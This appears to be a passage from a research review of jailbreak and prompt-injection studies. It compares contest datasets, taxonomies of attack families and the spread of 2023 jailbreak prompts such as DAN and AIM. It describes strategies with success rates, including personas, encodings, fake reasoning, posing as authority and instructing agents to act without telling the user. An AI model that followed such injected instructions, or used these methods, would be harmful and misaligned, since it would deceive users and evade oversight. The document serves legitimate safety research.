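Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the techniques. They gave it the 91 successful conversations without the model's final reply. On average, GPT-5 found 22% of the families that the human labellers had identified when it worked without the scheme, and 26% when it had the scheme. GPT-5 may have missed many of the techniques, or the families may be hard for anyone to tell apart using the definitions. Either way, researchers who use a model to apply this scheme to a larger collection should first check its labels by hand.

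### Bank accounts, passwords and emails

Other contests gave players narrower goals. In the online game Tensor Trust, each player protects a bank account by instructing a model to say "access granted" only to someone with the right code. Other players try to get in without it. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (*Tensor Trust*, 2023) collected 126,808 attacks, including 69,906 distinct texts.

The researchers applied topic modelling, a method that finds words that tend to occur together, to 3,912 successful attacks. It produced 41 topics, which they reduced to 16 strategies by discarding incoherent topics and merging similar ones. The most common strategies were asking directly (374 attacks) and using long runs of repeated characters (304). The 16 counts total 1,839, so at least half of the sample has no named strategy. The researchers call the counts very rough estimates.

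Tensor Trust also shows how a technique becomes popular. Most players began by asking directly, then took up a role-play in which the model is a talking door, then switched to a rare token that GPT-3.5 couldn't repeat properly. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a later study of the game, players could read the text and result of every attack on their own account. Toyer and colleagues saw players reuse ideas from attacks that had beaten them. Counts of each technique therefore partly measure copying, as they do on forums. They also reflect the weaknesses of one model, since GPT-3.5 was the defending model in 78% of the attacks on other players.

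In the game Gandalf, players try to extract a password from a model. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, ran a special version for five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. They randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications, and varied the order of the middle levels, each of which had a different defence. Researchers can therefore compare how people attack different defences, knowing that more skilled players didn't choose the harder ones. Forum data can't rule out that kind of self-selection.

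Pfister and colleagues classified the attacks by technique, following HackAPrompt's list. A technique's success rate in Gandalf depends heavily on which levels people used it on, because the levels have different defences. The final level combined three defences that every player who reached it had already beaten separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of those players, depending on the application, beat the combination.

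A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning let teams build defences as well as attack them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports 137,063 chats against 44 defences, some of which used complex filters. The dataset links each chat to the defence it attacked and includes multi-turn conversations. It is useful for studying how attackers adapt, but knowing which defence a chat targeted doesn't tell us which technique the attacker used.

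*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which players wrote emails designed to make a model use its email-sending tool. Players made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts. The organisers could easily tell when an attack had triggered the tool, but had more trouble deciding whether a failed email had been an attack. Their labelling left 23,911 of 137,946 submissions unclear in one batch and 13,796 of 32,169 in another. Keeping the failed emails is useful only if researchers can tell what the sender was trying to do. Damianakis and Psounis have since used their own classes to compare the contest's attacks with those in curated benchmarks.

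### Twenty-seven strategies against agents

The most detailed recent counts come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Entrants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools or operate a computer. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The other nine required only one of the two. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 271,588 distinct attempts by 464 people on 13 models.

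Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate among submissions was 12.8%. As in HackAPrompt, the rate depends on whether we count the attempts that people gave up on.

To classify the attacks, the researchers had a language model describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters. After using language models to summarise and condense the clusters and checking the result by hand, they ended with 27 strategies. Jiang and colleagues, who used a similar method on chat logs, kept 5,688 clusters. Much of that difference comes from how far each team chose to merge similar descriptions.

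Dziemian and colleagues then applied the final list to every attempt. Here are the four most common strategies and four others that help in comparing the contest with jailbreak collections:

| Strategy | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a valid reason for the action | 138,511 | 51.0% | 3.5% |
| Tell the agent to act without mentioning it | 119,485 | 44.0% | 3.0% |
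| Pose as the user or someone in authority | 111,270 | 41.0% | 3.4% |
| Hide the instruction in legitimate material | 103,305 | 38.0% | 3.4% |
| Insert fake reasoning | 13,878 | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Give the agent a new persona | 13,783 | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Present the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Appeal to emotion | 1,152 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Of the 27 strategies, fake reasoning had the highest success rate and emotional appeals the lowest, but 24 fell between 3.0% and 4.3%. An average attempt has four labels, so each strategy's rate includes the effects of several others. This probably makes the strategies look more alike than they are.

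The second most common strategy, telling agents to keep quiet, is largely a product of the rules, because in most scenarios an attack didn't count if the user could notice it. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't need this strategy, since the user is the attacker.

Some of the 27 strategies are also closely related. Damianakis and Psounis put fake reasoning, fake text boundaries, invented dialogue and forged tool results in one of their six classes.

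The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, and some may have used the same strategy repeatedly. The researchers couldn't find a good way to correct for this, so they left the counts unadjusted. Rare strategies can still be important. Simulations and fiction make up only 3.4% of attempts, but one person's simulation template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

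Gray Swan has continued to run the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Strategy counts from each round would help show how injection techniques are changing, but the organisers planned to use new scenarios and newer models each time, which would make the rounds harder to compare.

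### How the rules shape the families

Role-play is a good test of whether contests and forums produce the same families, because nearly every scheme has a category for it.

| Collection | What people were trying to do | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak ChatGPT | All pretending | 97% |
| Yu and colleagues | Jailbreak chatbots | Role play and virtual AI simulation | 80% |
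| Giarrusso and colleagues | Mixed tasks, many of them jailbreaks | Impersonation and fiction | 51% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Inject instructions into an agent | New personas, simulations and fiction | At most 8% |
| Toyer and colleagues | Get past a password check | Role-play, including the talking door | At most 3% |

Some of this difference comes from the definitions. Giarrusso and colleagues count a harmless-looking research setting as part of the family, while Toyer and colleagues' topic modelling left much of their sample without a label. But definitions alone probably don't explain a fall from 97% to 3%. A persona can get a chatbot to say things it wouldn't say in its usual character. An email assistant or a password checker may not refuse the action itself, so the attacker mainly has to make the instruction appear to come from someone entitled to give it. Posing as an authority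 does that more directly than inventing a character.

Pooling these collections and counting families would mostly measure how many injection prompts the pool contains. The Gray Swan data alone has almost 200 times as many attempts as Giarrusso and colleagues' contest has conversations.

Contest rules also affect how long the prompts are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a human contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. A DAN prompt of several hundred words would be unlikely to win, so a contest like this discourages the long prompts common in forum collections.

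Tensor Trust's organisers changed their rules after leading players kept reusing attacks on weakly defended accounts. Anyone attacking a lower-ranked player then had to follow restrictions, such as writing without vowels. The restrictions were meant to make attacks more varied and may well have done so, but they may also have led players to use odd spellings and encodings that nobody would otherwise have needed.

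Prizes also change who takes part and how hard they work. HackAPrompt's winning team spent days on trial and error, and some entrants built software to share and shorten prompts. Most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed spent no more than an afternoon. Contest data is therefore better evidence of what determined people can find than of what most users try.

### Do contest techniques work as jailbreaks?

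Schulhoff and colleagues argue that their contest is relevant to harmful content even though contestants were trying to elicit a harmless phrase. They reason that a method that makes a model produce an arbitrary sentence may also make it produce something toxic. They also point out that an attacker who wants to misuse a model's tools may need it to output an exact string, so a strict check is realistic.

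The argument about tools is convincing, but the one about toxic content is weaker. HackAPrompt entrants had to make a model output the contest's phrase when it had been instructed to do something else. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse that phrase, so a successful entry doesn't show that the method would overcome a trained refusal.

Toyer and colleagues tested whether prompt-injection attacks from the game Tensor Trust also work as jailbreaks. They adapted attacks from the game to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Bard for a joke about Kim Jong Un, a request all three chatbots refused when it was made plainly. They then tested three of the more promising attacks with ten wordings of the request. One worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Since the researchers had picked attacks that already showed some success, the typical attack from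 the game would probably do worse. For the most dangerous requests, they had to do further work by hand. Injection techniques can therefore work as jailbreaks, but a technique's popularity in the game doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

Pfister and colleagues make a case for contests that doesn't depend on individual techniques carrying over. They argue that fixed benchmarks contain old attacks that developers can easily block, and that programs that generate attacks tend to produce less variety than people do. Contest players see each response and adapt, as real attackers do. A password game also gives a clear measure of success, whereas many evaluations judge only whether a prompt looks malicious. Pfister and colleagues accept that extracting passwords is too narrow a task to support general conclusions about other applications.

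There is a strong case for using prompt-hacking competitions to study how attackers adapt or how well a defence holds up. They are less helpful for working out which jailbreak families are common, because the players are adapting to a password check. A contest could show this better if players had to obtain answers that current models refuse and the organisers published every attempt, with technique labels checked by several people. Giarrusso and colleagues' classroom contest was a small step in this direction, with one small model and 48 students.

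## Should a family be defined by wording or by why it works?

A surface-pattern scheme classifies jailbreak prompts by what they look like or say, while a mechanism-based scheme classifies them by why they supposedly work on the model. A mechanism-based scheme can therefore group into one family prompts that share no wording, such as the librarian text and the translated question about the murderer.

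Anyone can check a surface-pattern label by reading the prompt. If two people disagree about whether a prompt contains a persona, they can point to the sentence that creates it. But users keep changing the wording, so versions of one prompt can end up in different families, as versions of DAN did when Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by text similarity.

If families are defined by why prompts work, a prompt could keep its label however much someone rewords it, because the reason it works may stay the same. If two prompts exploit the same weakness, training that removes the weakness should also stop both. But the text of a prompt doesn't show why it works. That explanation comes from a theory about how the developer trained the model, and outsiders know little about how commercial models are trained.

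### Two ways safety training could fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt propose two failure modes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later schemes build on this theory.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user tells the detective-novel chatbot to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to help. The instruction is harmless, so the chatbot follows it. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely comes right after such a promise, so the chatbot then tends to continue and name the murderer.

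Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training procedure itself. They point to the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In outline, it is

$$J = \text{reward} - \beta\,(\text{drift from the earlier model}) + \gamma\,(\text{fit to pretraining text})$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two terms count. The reward covers what human raters prefer, including refusals. The other terms penalise the model for moving away from what it learned before, so even during safety training it is trading safety against its older habits. A bigger model trained on the same objective would face the same trade-off.

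To test the idea, the researchers took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and compared jailbreak prompts with altered versions of themselves. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to start with a cooperative opening, and to 6% when the opening was a plain greeting. Rules that banned the usual refusal phrases succeeded with 25% of requests, while the reversed rules succeeded with none. The baseline rate was 3%.

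These comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions matters, not just their presence. The first comparison is weak because 22% against 6% is only seven requests against two, which could plausibly be luck. Eight against none is harder to explain by luck.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. The translated question is an example, if the chatbot can read the language.

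Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in an encoded exchange. The smaller GPT-3.5 answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. This fits the theory well, because a model that can't understand a format has no gap there between what it understands and what its safety training covers. Role-play prompts, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. If both kinds of prompt exploited the same weakness, we might expect both to work better on the same model. But GPT-4 had also had more safety training, so its greater capability may not fully explain the results.

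The 34% success rate in the encoding example comes from prompts in which both the request and the answer were encoded. Encoding only the request succeeded for 9% of requests, and encoding only the answer for 6%. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of an encoded answer help steer the model away from refusing, which is also how they explain prescribed openings. Their leading example of mismatched generalisation therefore seems to work partly through competing objectives as well.

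Wei and colleagues also used the theory to design new jailbreak prompts. The most successful ones drew on both failure modes and beat the popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat. This shows that the theory is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that the two modes are separate. Wei and colleagues say they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses because they had no access to the companies' training.

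### A third weakness and a mixed category

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, try to make the two failure modes more precise by asking which region of a model's training each one occupies. They picture the pretraining text as one large domain. Inside it lie the answers that the later training data marks as helpful and those it marks as harmful, and each answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1 on both qualities. If $P$ is the pretraining domain, $H$ the helpful domain and $X$ the harmful one, their account comes to this:

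| Weakness | Where it lies | Why safeguards fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | $H \cap X$ | An answer is both helpful and harmful, and the model may favour helpfulness |
| Mismatched generalisation | $P$ outside $H \cup X$ | The later training never reached this material |
| Lack of robustness | Thinly covered parts of $X$ | The model saw too few examples to refuse reliably, so small changes to a request can matter |

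They added the third row, which covers small changes to the text, including strings that a program finds by trial and error. Wei and colleagues' two modes don't describe these changes especially well.

The last two rows are hard to tell apart, though, because one describes a region with no safety examples and the other a region with too few. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot's trainers included three misspelled questions among thousands. A successful misspelled question could belong in either row, depending on how many examples count as enough. To decide, we would have to see the training data and judge which examples resemble the prompt, and we can't see the training data for commercial models.

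Peláez-González and colleagues then add a category for mixed attacks, which combine techniques from at least two of the other groups. This is a large concession for a scheme meant to classify prompts by why they work, because the label shows only that there is more than one reason. Three weaknesses can combine in four ways (three pairs, or all three together), and the scheme puts every combination in the same category. Two mixed attacks might share only one weakness, so a developer can't tell from the label what to fix.

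The mixed category may also be large if we apply the scheme to wild prompts. Jiang and colleagues found about six techniques in an average prompt from chat logs. Many of those techniques may exploit the same weakness, so we can't assume that most wild prompts are mixed, but the strongest prompts in Wei and colleagues' tests were. It would be simpler to use a multi-label version of the scheme that records each weakness a prompt seems to exploit.

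### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared benchmarks for AI systems, went the other way and allowed each prompt only one label. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out its taxonomy in February in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, also known as Jailbreak 0.7. It has four families, which divide into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms:

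| Family | General idea |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Change the surface of a request while keeping its meaning, for example by paraphrase or misspelling |
| Encoding abuse | Put the request in another representation, such as a code or a data format |
| Overt carriers | Surround the request with open instructions, such as a persona or a claim that the rules no longer apply |
| Composition and ordering | Arrange material within the prompt so that its structure disguises the request |

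The eight categories include role-play and template jailbreaks, wrappers and schemas, and content framing and deception.

Maple and colleagues wanted a scheme that could support a benchmark over many years. If a prompt can belong to several categories, it may count several times towards a benchmark's coverage, and two organisations may report different success rates for the same category because they put different prompts in it. Maple and colleagues therefore assign each prompt only to its dominant mechanism, and leave it out for now if no mechanism clearly dominates. They also require each split in the tree to use a single criterion, so that one branch can't divide by format and intention at once.

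They drew up six requirements, including these two rules, and then applied them to earlier schemes. By their count, HackAPrompt's list meets two of the six and the domain-based taxonomy meets one. No earlier scheme in the comparison meets more than three. Their own meets all six, which is not surprising because it was built to those requirements. A researcher who wanted to record combinations would have written a different list.

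The single-label rule is easier to follow in a benchmark than in a forum collection. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, kept the taxonomy unchanged in October and used it to choose 12 attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. They applied these attacks to prepared requests, so they knew how each prompt was made. Someone labelling a DAN prompt from Reddit has to infer the dominant mechanism from a page of text that may contain a persona, an override and a list of rules. Choosing the wrong one matters little at the level of families, because all three count as overt carriers. A persona wrapped around an encoded request is harder to label, and two careful readers might well disagree about which mechanism is dominant.

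Leaving out prompts with no dominant mechanism makes the labels tidier, but it removes some of the most interesting cases. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it may also remove some of the most successful ones. The taxonomy also excludes multi-turn and multilingual attacks, although its requirements include covering translation attacks.

Version 1.0 left the taxonomy unchanged, which is only mild evidence that it is stable, because only eight months had passed and the benchmark team selected known attacks rather than looking for new ones. Authorised auditors can inspect the records, but outsiders can't check how the team labelled those attacks because MLCommons keeps the attack set private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on it.

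The taxonomy also gives each mechanism a prevalence value, which is its share of the evidence base from which Maple and colleagues built the scheme. They gathered that evidence by searching academic databases and GitHub lists of attacks for English-language material from 2015 to 2025 that described the attack in enough detail to classify it. They counted reusable kinds of attack rather than individual prompts, so the Narotica template's popularity in WildChat would not add to the count. A technique that researchers like to write about could have a high prevalence value even if hardly any ordinary users had tried it.

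### What "mechanism" means in each scheme

Maple and colleagues call their taxonomy "mechanism-first", but they define a mechanism as the way an attacker manipulates the prompt. Wei and colleagues are trying to explain what goes wrong in the model. The two meanings produce different groups, as we can see by placing some common techniques according to the examples that the researchers give:

| Technique | Failure mode | MLCommons family |
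|---|---|---|
| Persona template | Competing objectives | Overt carriers |
| Harmless educational framing | Competing objectives | Composition and ordering |
| Harmful request among unrelated ones | Mismatched generalisation | Composition and ordering |
| Encoded request | Mismatched generalisation | Encoding abuse |
| Altered spelling | Mismatched generalisation | Perturbation |

Peláez-González and colleagues might move the last row to lack of robustness. Mismatched generalisation is spread across three MLCommons families, and the composition and ordering family contains examples of both failure modes. A developer who learned that a model was weak against that family would know what the prompts looked like, but not which training failure to suspect.

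Giarrusso and colleagues use "mechanism" in a similarly loose way. They define each of their seven families by the "primary mechanism" through which its prompts get past safeguards, but the families include impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, which a reader can spot in the text. Damianakis and Psounis also say that their six classes of prompt injection follow mechanism. Most of these schemes classify techniques, which fall somewhere between wording and cause, so a scheme described as sorting by mechanism may not sort by cause.

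This makes the MLCommons families easier to apply, since people can recognise an encoded request without a theory of how the model works. It also means the taxonomy could work well in a benchmark even if Wei and colleagues' theory were wrong.

### Do prompts in one class succeed and fail together?

If competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are real weaknesses, techniques that exploit the same one should tend to succeed on the same models. Wei and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, though not to test this prediction. The table groups eight of their techniques by the failure mode the paper assigns to each.

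| Failure mode | Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Persona template from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Competing objectives | Prescribed opening | 22% | 0% |
| Competing objectives | Ban on phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Competing objectives | Restricted writing style | 22% | 25% |
| Mismatched generalisation | Request among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
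| Mismatched generalisation | Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Mismatched generalisation | Imitation of a reference website | 38% | 0% |
| Mismatched generalisation | Altered spelling | 9% | 0% |

A technique's failure mode is a poor predictor of how well it worked on Claude. In each group, some techniques worked about as well on Claude as on GPT-4, while others that had worked on GPT-4 failed completely. With 32 requests, one success changes the rate by about three percentage points, so the small differences are not meaningful, but a fall from 75% to zero is too large to be noise.

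Wei and colleagues have a likely explanation for that fall. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and they report a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on it (although their results include 9% for one developer-mode prompt). Claude even refused a harmless control request inside these templates, so it had apparently learned to recognise the look of a role-play jailbreak. The training stopped one technique but left others in the same supposed class working, as we would expect if jailbreaks naturally grouped by surface pattern rather than by failure mode.

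A defender of the theory could plausibly answer that a conflict between objectives has many triggers, and that Anthropic removed one without resolving the conflict. But if a class is kept whether or not its members behave alike, the theory needs some other test that could show it is wrong.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model may resist several attack techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination lies outside what safety training covered. The researchers present this as a validation of mismatched generalisation. However, competing objectives predict much the same result, since each added technique could put more pressure on the model to comply. Distinguishing the two failure modes would require a case where they predict different results.

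In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) question whether gaps in safety training are the main problem. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They then examined when a prompt that works on one model also works on another.

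To compare two models, they gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt. For each prompt they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, and linked them in a graph. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their graphs:

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

When two models were very similar by this measure, a prompt's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on the other. For less similar models, it was only sometimes a good guide.

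Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another, using only the other's answers to harmless requests. The imitator's representations became more like those of the model it imitated, and jailbreak prompts that worked on the imitator became more effective against that model. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely safety training's failure to generalise.

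That conclusion may be too strong. A model that imitates another also picks up some of its abilities, and mismatched generalisation concerns abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Two models with similar abilities might therefore have similar gaps in their safety training. Angell and colleagues say the specific mechanism is unknown. Their analysis also compares models rather than classes of jailbreak, so it doesn't show whether prompts in one class share a representation.

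Data of this kind could provide a better test, though. For each strategy, we could take its success rate on every model and subtract that model's average, so that weakly trained models don't make everything look related. We could then calculate the correlation $r$ between each pair of strategies across the models and compare the averages:

$$\Delta = \bar{r}_{\text{same class}} - \bar{r}_{\text{different classes}}$$

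A $\Delta$ well above zero would be evidence for the classes, as long as the strategies in a class didn't also share their wording. If $\Delta$ were close to zero, the classes would be useful for little more than organizing a literature review.

Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could also help test whether a mechanism class is real. Researchers have used them to tell successful jailbreak prompts from unsuccessful ones. If a class is real, a probe trained on some of its techniques should also work on the others, and should do worse on techniques from a different class. Telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts wouldn't be enough, because a probe could do that using a single signal common to every jailbreak.

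Wei and colleagues identified two plausible ways for safety training to fail, and their experiments fit both. The results above don't yet establish that every jailbreak prompt fits one of them, or that the prompts in each group share a cause.

### The case for sorting by wording

Someone running a detector has to judge a prompt by its text, usually before the model replies. A moderator who removes a post may have to explain why to its author. For both, the description "this text assigns the model a persona without rules" is more useful than a claim about training objectives, and it stays true whatever researchers later discover about the model.

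In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by how users write them, regardless of the technical cause, and borrowed terms from online communities so that practitioners would understand the labels. Their five categories for chatbots include fictional role-play and expert impersonation. They admit that the second could fit inside the first, but when they tried examples, most recent models refused the expert prompts outright, while some of the fictional ones still worked. Classifying by cause would probably put both kinds under competing objectives and hide this difference. The trials were informal and show only that a distinction visible in the text can matter in practice.

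Mustafa and colleagues still rely on some theory when they match each category to the stage of a company's filtering that it supposedly evades. They describe their diagram of these stages as a hypothesis, since companies rarely publish such details. A reader can ignore the matching and still use the categories, which is an advantage of starting from the text.

A surface-pattern scheme can also be based on a theory. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) criticises earlier classifications as ad hoc and sorts techniques by the level of language they alter: spelling, vocabulary, grammar, meaning, or the use of language in context. This theory comes from linguistics and would hold even if developers trained their models in a completely different way. The scheme records the intended harm separately, because one technique can serve many harms. Like other schemes, it has difficulty classifying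 prompts that combine techniques, since a single prompt may work at several levels.

The standard objection to defining families by wording is that surface patterns go out of date. For detectors this is a manageable problem, since weekly retraining kept Piet and colleagues' detector accurate without any theory of why the prompts worked.

Mechanism-based schemes can also go out of date. Wei and colleagues' account describes models trained to comply or refuse, and OpenAI moved from that approach to safe-completion training with GPT-5. Helpfulness and safety may still conflict under the new training, but not necessarily in the same cases, so a prompt's mechanism class could change while its wording and surface label stay the same. If the maintainers of a collection record the techniques visible in each prompt and keep any explanation in a separate field, they can replace the explanation later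 without rereading the prompts.

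## Which families dominated from 2022 to 2026?

In 2023, most of the widely shared jailbreak prompts gave ChatGPT a persona, usually DAN or a close variant, or claimed to switch it into a special mode. We know this because Shen and colleagues collected shared prompts throughout that year. For 2024 to 2026, we have only separate samples that measure different things, so claims about which family dominated in those years apply only to the sample they are based on.

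### Eleven families from 2023

Shen and colleagues examined 11 large groups of prompts with similar wording. The table lists these families in order of first appearance and gives the size of each as the number of accounts that shared a prompt from it. The number of accounts is a better guide to popularity than the number of prompts, because a few people can post many prompts. On one Discord server, for example, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts.

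| Family | General idea | Accounts | Average tokens | First sighting (2023) | Last sighting (2023) | Main platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The model becomes DAN, a character without rules | 39 | 426 | 8 Jan | 11 Oct | Several |
| Opposite | One role answers normally and a second contradicts it | 14 | 454 | 8 Jan | 20 Aug | Several |
| Advanced | A supposed developer mode, combined with other techniques | 40 | 934 | 8 Feb | 15 Nov | Several |
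| Toxic or Start Prompt | A long DAN text | 35 | 1,122 | 10 Feb | 20 Oct | Several |
| Guidelines | New rules replace the developer's | 16 | 496 | 16 Feb | 6 Sep | Several |
| Virtualization | The model simulates a machine in a fictional world | 7 | 850 | 28 Feb | 7 May | Several |
| Fictional | The request involves invented characters or places | 16 | 647 | 9 Mar | 29 Nov | Several |
| Toxic or Start Prompt | AIM and similar amoral personas | 39 | 514 | 11 Mar | 7 Dec | Several |
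| Anarchy | The model gives unethical or amoral answers | 22 | 328 | 3 Apr | 9 Sep | Discord |
| Narrative | The model answers in the form of a story | 24 | 1,050 | 28 May | 18 Dec | FlowGPT only |
| Exception | The conversation is supposedly exempt from the usual rules | 32 | 588 | 16 Aug | 17 Dec | FlowGPT only |

Except for Basic and Advanced, the match between names and figures is inferred from each group's keywords. The keywords don't distinguish Toxic (profane answers) from Start Prompt (a set opening), so two rows carry both names. The matches for Narrative and Exception are the next least certain.

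The families overlapped rather than replacing one another. Eight of the 11 had appeared by 11 March 2023, about 100 days after ChatGPT's release, and nine were circulating at the same time in April. Advanced appeared a month after Basic, and people shared both for the next eight months.

The dates when families first appear in the collection are probably a little late. Walker posted the original DAN prompt in December 2022, but the Basic family doesn't appear until 8 January 2023. Shen and colleagues found fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December, so they could easily have missed the start of a family.

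The Basic family disappears after 11 October, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to OpenAI's repeated fixes. The disappearance is probably real, because their Reddit data continues for another 50 days and their Discord data for another 75. But it applies only to the original DAN text and its close variants. People were still sharing prompts from the Fictional family, which also has "DAN" as a keyword, in late November. Narrative and Exception prompts were still appearing about a week before Christmas, when the collection was nearly over, so they may well have continued into 2024.

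Which prompt dominated 2023 depends on the measure. Advanced ranks first by number of accounts, just ahead of Basic and the AIM group. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), which tests how small changes to a prompt affect a model's answers, reports that AIM had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat on 29 November 2023, followed by a developer-mode prompt. Those votes had built up over months, and Shen and colleagues say the site had stopped adding prompts in May, so the vote ranking favours prompts from the spring.

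In WildChat, DAN ranks first by number of users and Narotica by number of occurrences. Narotica isn't among the top ten keywords of any of the 11 families. Apparently, a small group can use a prompt heavily even if it rarely appears on prompt-sharing sites.

### How the families moved between platforms

New families usually started on Reddit or Discord. The Basic family first appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, and its variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. Families tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

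Anarchy spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues think this was deliberate, since its users had asked others not to repost the prompts. Counting 142 days from its first sighting puts its arrival on Reddit around 23 August, 17 days before its last sighting anywhere. A researcher watching only Reddit would have dated the family to late summer and thought it very short-lived, although Discord users had been sharing it since April.

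Until the end of August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to people who had begun to package a prompt with a model and publish the two on a website as a ready-made service, using forums more to advertise it. Someone who uses such a service doesn't need to copy the prompt or even see it. If they are right, counts of copied prompts became a less reliable measure of how much jailbreak prompts were used in late 2023.

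If the match in the table is correct, 32 accounts shared Exception in about four months, all on FlowGPT. That is roughly one new account every four days, compared with one a week for Basic and Advanced. Because FlowGPT supplied so much of the data by late 2023, Exception was not necessarily the most popular family across all platforms at the time.

Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had shared and refined jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. Together they posted about 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection if no prompt is counted twice. The most prolific was a Discord account that posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and soon moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to targeting GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Discord accounts that shared jailbreaks posted 2.6 each on average, compared with about 1.6 on FlowGPT and 1.2 on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. This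 is consistent with people developing prompts on Discord and publishing finished ones elsewhere, but a few very active Discord users could also explain the difference.

Large families spread much further than small ones. Families with fewer than nine prompts reached two sources on average, through two accounts, over 42 days. Large families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread the prompts that work and let the others disappear. That probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison is partly circular because a family needs many variants to count as large, and producing them takes time and people. The researchers' tests also found the large families only slightly more successful than the rest.

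### Did prompts grow longer?

The average jailbreak prompt got longer during 2023, with peaks in June, September and November. Shen and colleagues point out that OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with better safeguards in those three months. Users may have responded by adding more instructions to their prompts. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March, which wasn't a peak, so the evidence for a link is modest.

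The new families weren't any longer than the old ones. The first five in the table average 686 tokens and the last five average 625, if we give each family equal weight. The longest of all appeared in February. So the growth must have come from somewhere else, and there are at least three candidates:

- users kept adding text to templates they already had;
- the small groups outside the top 11 got longer;
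- the collection took in more prompts from FlowGPT, where Narrative prompts averaged 1,050 tokens.

The first would be a real change in how people write jailbreaks, while the third would mostly be a change in where the researchers found them. Comparing successive versions of the same prompt would help separate the two, because searching in different places couldn't make a prompt longer if people were only copying it.

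### What the samples from 2024 to 2026 count

Shen and colleagues planned to update JailbreakHub twice a year, but the data in their published study end in December 2023. For the period after that, we have to piece the history together from samples made for other purposes.

| When people wrote the prompts | Sample | What came first | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023–May 2024 | Seven well-known prompts in WildChat | DAN or Narotica | Users or occurrences |
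| 2023–24 | Chat logs in *WildTeaming at Scale* | Role play | Techniques |
| Jan–May 2025 | 198 items from online communities | Psychological manipulation | Success in tests |
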